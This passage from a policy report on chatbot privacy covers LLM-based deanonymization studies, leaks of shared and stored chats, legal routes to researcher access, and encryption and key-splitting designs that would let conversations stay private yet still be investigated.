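| Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* | 24 interviews with scientists who mentioned published work | Matched 6 to specific publications |
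| Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx* | All 1,250 interviews | 43 verified matches (3.4%) |
| Wen and Li | 822 invented interviews based on real people | The best models named 47–48% |
| Ko and colleagues | 30 ChatGPT conversations with names masked | Named one person |
| Pham and colleagues | About 30 programmers | Linked at least one chat to the right person for 50–75% |
| Pham and colleagues | 500 to 1,500 WildChat users | The same for up to 10% |

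Each of Li's attempts took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) also identified some of the interviewees. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, they compare the work to hours of effort by a human investigator.

The 3.4% is the most useful figure for a real release, although it counts only matches that Wen and Li could verify. At that rate, a company that published the chats of a million equally recognizable people would expose 34,000 of them. The rate for the invented interviews was much higher partly because they were based on people who had all introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. Most chatbot users have left fewer traces online. Removing names helped little. After Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of interviews that models could identify, at least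 one model still identified 85% of them.

Pham and colleagues tested whether a provider that has someone's old chats could recognize new ones sent anonymously. At the settings they used, the method also wrongly matched up to 10% of users whose earlier chats it did not have. Rewriting the prompts to disguise their style made almost no difference. The result suggests that OpenAI could link some de-identified training copies back to an account, though it has promised not to. That might be the only way for the young man's parents to find his deleted chats, but it would also expose people who had been told their chats were anonymous.

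### Can summaries leak private details too?

Clio's summaries reveal much less than transcripts do, but the method has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using invented medical chats. An attacker who knew a user's age, gender and one symptom could recover the user's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The success rate fell when Clio analyzed more conversations.

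Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to test the data from its 2026 pilot, and they could not identify anyone. Anthropic considers the attack impractical because outsiders would have to get their own conversations into a random sample without knowing when the company was taking it. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not test for this attack, and that a researcher in the program, or someone close to one, might know more about a study than an ordinary outsider. The audit is good evidence that the published summaries are safe, but weaker evidence about future studies with more participants. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size, which should make the attack harder and hide more of the rare cases.

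### What did people agree to?

Li told Anthropic about the recognizable interviews the day after their release and asked it to take them down. Anthropic answered that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published. It called its removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." But the interviewer had told the general workers, the largest group, that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Many of them could reasonably have taken this as a promise of anonymity. Anthropic clarified the dataset's description and left the interviews online.

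Users in company studies agree to even less. Few people who leave the default training setting on will have thought about research. For METR's study, Anthropic used coding sessions only from people who had allowed it to train on those sessions. People who donate their chats make the clearest choice, but they can't consent for the other people they mention. If the woman donated her biopsy chat, she would also donate what she wrote about her husband.

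### Could researchers demand access?

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must be studying risks to society, which include serious harm to mental health. They apply to a national regulator, which in OpenAI's case would be Ireland's. They must work for a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and make their results free to read. The procedure has been open since October 2025.

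The right applies only to services that the European Commission has designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. At the start of 2026, the Commission was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT. If it is designated as a search engine, conversations that don't involve a search might not be covered. Researchers have a stronger case when the chatbot is part of a service that the Commission has already designated, such as Grok on X or Meta AI on Facebook. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X that covers Grok.

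Britain could go further, because the 2025 law that lets Ofcom preserve a dead child's data also allows ministers to require online services to give information to independent safety researchers. Like Ofcom's power, this power might not cover every chatbot.

Moore and colleagues propose that companies share anonymized records of harmful conversations through secure repositories, along with borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. The borderline cases would let researchers compare conversations that ended badly with similar ones that didn't.

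Companies object that this would endanger users' privacy. The re-identification experiments support that objection to publishing chats, but they don't rule out letting a few approved researchers read chats in a secure room, with no way to copy them or search the web. OpenAI and Google already let reviewers read some conversations to improve their products, so it would be odd to call it a greater intrusion when a suicide researcher reads them. Users could still object to another stranger reading their chats, but a company could reduce that problem by asking permission first.

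Tamkin and colleagues also mention the concern that usage data can reveal a company's customer base to competitors. Anthropic says its pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. Confidentiality agreements can deal with the first problem, and a regulator could deal with the second by limiting the number of studies. OpenAI has shown that it can supervise outsiders on its own premises. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a secure on-site environment for four organizations evaluating its models, safeguards and monitoring.

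Under Article 40, a company can ask the regulator to change a request that would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it has to suggest another way to provide the data. It can also object that it no longer has the data, which will usually be true of a chat that a user deleted more than a month earlier.

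## Can conversations be kept private and still be investigated?

A chatbot company can store conversations in a form its own staff can't read, but then investigators can't get the text from the company either. They need someone else who has a copy or the decryption key. Most large chatbots don't work this way yet. Since 2025, readable chats have leaked repeatedly, mostly through share links and smaller companies.

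The leaks and designs described here are as of early December 2026, and the legal points are American.

### Chats that leaked

When a user shares a conversation, the chatbot puts a snapshot of it on a separate web page. In 2025 ChatGPT also had an option that let search engines find the page. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reports that OpenAI removed the option after Fast Company found thousands of chats in Google's results. Some users may have thought they were only sharing a link with a friend. By then a researcher had copied nearly 100,000 of the chats, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*.

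OpenAI also asked search engines to drop the pages. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reports that nearly 50,000 disappeared from Google but 110,000 were still in the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages.

Grok's share button caused a larger leak that August. It created pages that search engines could list, apparently without telling users. The BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* counted nearly 300,000, while Forbes counted more than 370,000. The usual remedy is a line of code that tells search engines not to list a page, but it doesn't remove copies others have already made.

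In July 2026, Reddit users found shared Claude chats through Google, at least 200 of them according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*. Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines a list of shared chats and that nobody can guess the addresses. *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the search soon stopped working but many of the links stayed live. Anthropic is right that these users had chosen to share their chats, but it had plenty of warning, because OpenAI and xAI had made much the same mistake a year earlier.

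Chat & Ask AI exposed conversations that its users had not shared. The app passes messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it kept its own copies in a database with the wrong access settings. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a security researcher could read 300 million messages, including questions about suicide, from more than 25 million people. He copied a million messages to study them. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) gives 406 million records and 18 million users, perhaps because it counts something other than messages. A rule that lets each account read only its own data would fix this kind of error.

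In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found an unprotected storage folder belonging to 302.ai, a service that offers AI models from many companies. The folder held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Nobody has confirmed that criminals also found it. In November, Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, disclosed a breach that exposed some chats from Notion's AI assistant (Ofonagoro, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, 2026), and many Notion users had probably never heard of Fireworks.

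An experiment by the security company Dragos suggests that other thefts go unnoticed. From July to November, its researchers sent about two million prompts to popular AI services. Each prompt contained a web address or a password-like credential that existed nowhere else, so anyone who used one must have got it from the prompt. Outsiders visited the addresses and tried the credentials, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

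That month OpenRouter, which forwards prompts to many hosting companies, dropped three of those companies because attackers had been stealing prompts there. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) also reports that 125 of OpenRouter's connections lost their zero-data-retention status, which customers had relied on but had no way to check.

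### Why encryption works differently for a chatbot

Signal's servers only pass on messages they can't read, but a chatbot's servers need the readable text because the model turns the words into numbers to calculate a reply. AI News points out that the provider is itself one end of the conversation, and that features such as long-term memory need the text again later.

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but it is far too slow for a large chatbot. "End-to-end encrypted" is therefore a weaker guarantee for chatbots than for messaging. At best, only the software that generates the reply can decrypt the message, and nobody at the company can read it then or later.

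### Three ways to limit who can read a chat

The simplest way to keep conversations private is to run the model on the user's own phone or computer. The company receives nothing, but a model small enough for a phone is much less capable than the largest ones.

A company can also run the model on its servers and encrypt the saved history with a key that only the user has. Proton's chatbot Lumo does this. Its servers still read each message to answer it, so users have to trust Proton not to keep another copy.

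Sealed hardware, usually called confidential computing, reduces the need for that trust. It works roughly like this:

1. A chip in the server encrypts the memory in which the model runs, so that the people who operate the server can't look inside.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a key that the chip's maker built in.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved software.
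4. If they match, the device encrypts the message so that only the sealed software can read it.
5. The model replies, also in encrypted form, and the server erases the text.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses this approach for requests too demanding for an iPhone, and Apple publishes the server software for outsiders to inspect. Meta's Private Processing does something similar for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Confer, a chatbot from Signal founder Moxie Marlinspike, combines sealed hardware with a saved history that only the user can decrypt.

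Researchers showed in October 2025 that the seal can fail. Their attack, TEE.fail, extracted secrets from protected areas of Intel and AMD server chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. It requires physical access to the server, which the data center's operator has but most hackers don't. The fingerprint proves only which software is running, so someone still has to read that software to find out whether it leaks data.

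### What happened to OpenAI's plans

In August 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI was "very serious" about encrypting ChatGPT, probably starting with temporary chats, but had no timeline (Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025)). In November, OpenAI's long-term roadmap included encrypting chats on the user's device. Automated systems would look for danger, and a "small, highly vetted team" might review threats to someone's life. OpenAI did not explain how the team would read messages that OpenAI can't decrypt. Presumably the user's device or the scanning software would have to send the team the text.

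OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in August 2026. It is for businesses and excludes the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, according to Axios. OpenAI does not appear to have released anything similar for ordinary users.

In October, ordinary users instead got locked chats, which use a four-digit PIN to hide chosen conversations from anyone looking at the screen. According to *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026), the feature adds no end-to-end encryption and doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps the chats or whether it trains on them. Police with a warrant can therefore still ask OpenAI for the locked chats.

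For a bereaved family, the lock could be worse than encryption, because resetting a forgotten PIN permanently deletes every locked chat and OpenAI's support staff can't recover them. Parents who had opened their son's phone might delete his last conversations while trying to read them. On some phones the device's passcode also opens locked chats, so they should try that first.

### Who could read a conversation under each design?

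The table assumes that the company has built no special way in.

| | Model on the user's device | History encrypted with the user's key | Sealed hardware that stores nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police with a warrant | Chats saved on the device, if they can unlock it | Account data and unreadable text, unless they find the key | Account data; chats only from the device |
| Estate | Chats saved on the device | Unreadable text, unless the user left the key | Chats saved on the device |
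| Incident investigator | The device's copy and perhaps the model | Flags and reviewers' notes, but no saved text | The exact software version and any alerts, but no text |
| Researcher | Donated chats | Donated chats | Donated chats, or statistics that the sealed software can release |
| Company's safety scan | None, unless the app includes one | Can check each message as the model answers, but not old chats | Can run inside the seal; staff see only what it sends out |

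A company like Proton can read a message while answering it, so a court might order the company to copy a suspect's future messages. With sealed hardware, the company would first have to change the software, and the new software's fingerprint would appear on the public list.

Sealed hardware can also give an investigator better evidence of which model answered. If the fingerprint covers the model as well as the surrounding software, the list will show any change, even if the model's name stays the same.

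A safety scan is harder to replace, because reviewers weed out its many false alarms by reading the conversations. If they see only "violence, severe," they have to either ignore the alert or report someone they know almost nothing about. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that sealed systems can support strong safeguards without routine human access, though he lists appeals and incidents among the challenges.

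OpenAI's business system avoids this problem by leaving the text with the customer, who can investigate and choose to share it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says the customer holds the case while OpenAI holds the alert. A bank can employ people to investigate an alert, but with a personal account, the only person holding the text may be the one who is in danger or planning an attack.

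### Keeping only the flagged chats

A provider could erase most chats after a short period, but keep those its software flags as serious for longer and restrict access to them. Anthropic already handles flagged chats partly this way, though it doesn't automatically erase the rest of a user's history.

But the same safety software determines which chats are kept. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself and the software doesn't flag the chat. The provider would erase the chat on schedule, along with the evidence that the software had failed. Holds should therefore also start when someone outside the company reports a death, as British coroners can already arrange when a child dies.

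Automatic holds would also collect very sensitive material. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If that rate still applies to its current 1.2 billion weekly users, the holds could cover 1.8 million people in a single week. Most of them will never be part of an investigation, but their conversations from the worst moments of their lives would be stored together, where a thief could steal them all at once.

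### Letting the user choose a reader

A user could decide in advance who may read her chats after she dies. In an encrypted service, her device would lock a copy of her key so that only the chosen person could open it, and the provider would release that copy after seeing a death certificate. Apple's Legacy Contact is a working example for photos, notes and other iCloud data. The contact needs proof of death and an access key that the user created in advance.

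Few 22-year-olds plan for their own death, and one who is thinking about suicide may not choose anyone to receive their conversations. The provider could ask everyone when they open an account, but many people would skip the question. Leaving the choice to users also doesn't help their victims. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, would probably not have given her executor access to his conversations.

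### Splitting the key

A provider could encrypt each conversation history with a key split into parts, so that no single institution holds the whole key. A court might hold one part and a privacy regulator another, with a third kept in reserve in case either loses its part.

A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 makes this possible. Suppose the key is the number 7. The user's device picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line

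y = 7 + 5x

It gives the court the point (1, 12), the regulator (2, 17) and the reserve (3, 22). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point is not enough, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers and slightly different arithmetic, so a single part reveals nothing about the key.

The US government tried a split key in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which was meant to encrypt phone calls. Two federal agencies were each to hold half of every chip's key and combine the halves when police had legal authority. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass police access and keep the encryption. Hardly anyone bought the chip, and the government gave up on it.

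The institutions may also be less independent than they look. If both are in the same country, one new law could make them cooperate. Putting them in different countries would make that harder, but it would also slow legitimate investigations, as British Columbia's dispute with OpenAI suggests.

Losing the encryption key is also a danger. OpenAI lets some business customers manage their own keys and warns that once a key is lost, the data is "irretrievable by design" (OpenAI).

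### Secure rooms for researchers

In a secure room, approved researchers work on the provider's or a regulator's computers and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY, which covers the health records of tens of millions of patients in England, is stricter. Researchers write their analysis using invented data, and the system runs it on the real records, which the researchers don't see. It also publishes a log of what they ran.

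This would work well for counting how often a chatbot suggests a crisis line, but less well for finding out how a conversation went wrong, because somebody has to read the conversation. Anthropic's Clio has the same limit. The room also needs readable text, so a provider that encrypted everyone's history with users' own keys would have nothing to put in it. Google has avoided that problem in its Recorder app by producing statistics inside sealed hardware, but someone has to choose the questions before the provider erases the text.

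### Proving that nobody changed the text

A signed log could help show whether a user has edited an exported chat, or whether OpenAI replaced conversations as the publishers allege, without exposing the text.

For every message, the chatbot's software would calculate a short code from the words and a secret random number. Changing one word would give a completely different code. Without the random number, someone could guess a short message, calculate its code and see whether it matched. The company would sign the code and the date, and the user's device would keep a copy. Anyone with the text and the random number could then recalculate the code to check that the text is genuine.

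Facebook introduced a similar system for encrypted Messenger chats in 2016. When someone reports an abusive message, Facebook can confirm who sent it, even though the company couldn't read the message before the report. Web browsers use a related kind of public log to catch forged security certificates. These logs combine codes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one code represents the whole collection. Proving that one of a billion conversations is in the collection takes about 30 codes, because 1 doubled 30 times is just over a billion.

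No large chatbot provider appears to keep such a log of conversations. The log could show that a chat was missing, but it couldn't restore the text. Even after a user deleted a chat, the log would still show that it took place and exactly when, and police might be able to get that record without a warrant for content.

### Will other people use a store built for investigators?

Intruders will probably exploit access built for investigators, as they have with wiretapping systems. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the interception functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024, hackers linked to China broke into American phone companies and reportedly reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. A store of chats would be a more tempting target because it would hold years of past conversations.

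Chats kept for one purpose can be used for another without a security breach. OpenAI can open the chats it saved for the copyright case to meet its legal obligations, which would include a valid police warrant. A chat kept only because of a dispute over newspaper articles could become evidence against the person who deleted it.

One objection to making records unreadable is that a company can use them to avoid scrutiny. When two people exchange encrypted messages, each has a copy, so a victim can show the police what the other person wrote. In a chatbot conversation, only the user has a readable copy. If the user dies and nobody can open his phone, the company can truthfully say it doesn't know what the chatbot told him, even though it chose the design that keeps it from knowing.

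Encryption would sometimes hurt the company too, since OpenAI relies on the chats for its defense in the Raine case. But a family generally has to prove its claim, so missing text usually hurts the family more.

The danger of misuse is a much stronger argument against permanently storing everyone's chats than against freezing one account for a few months after a death and having a judge decide who may read it. An encrypted service could keep the account's unreadable file for the same period, in case the family later finds the key. But to save chats that the user had deleted in his last week, it would have to keep unreadable copies of everyone's deleted chats for a while. The woman with the biopsy result might accept that, since her husband couldn't read the copy without her key, or she might decide that her chat hasn't been deleted if the company still has a copy.
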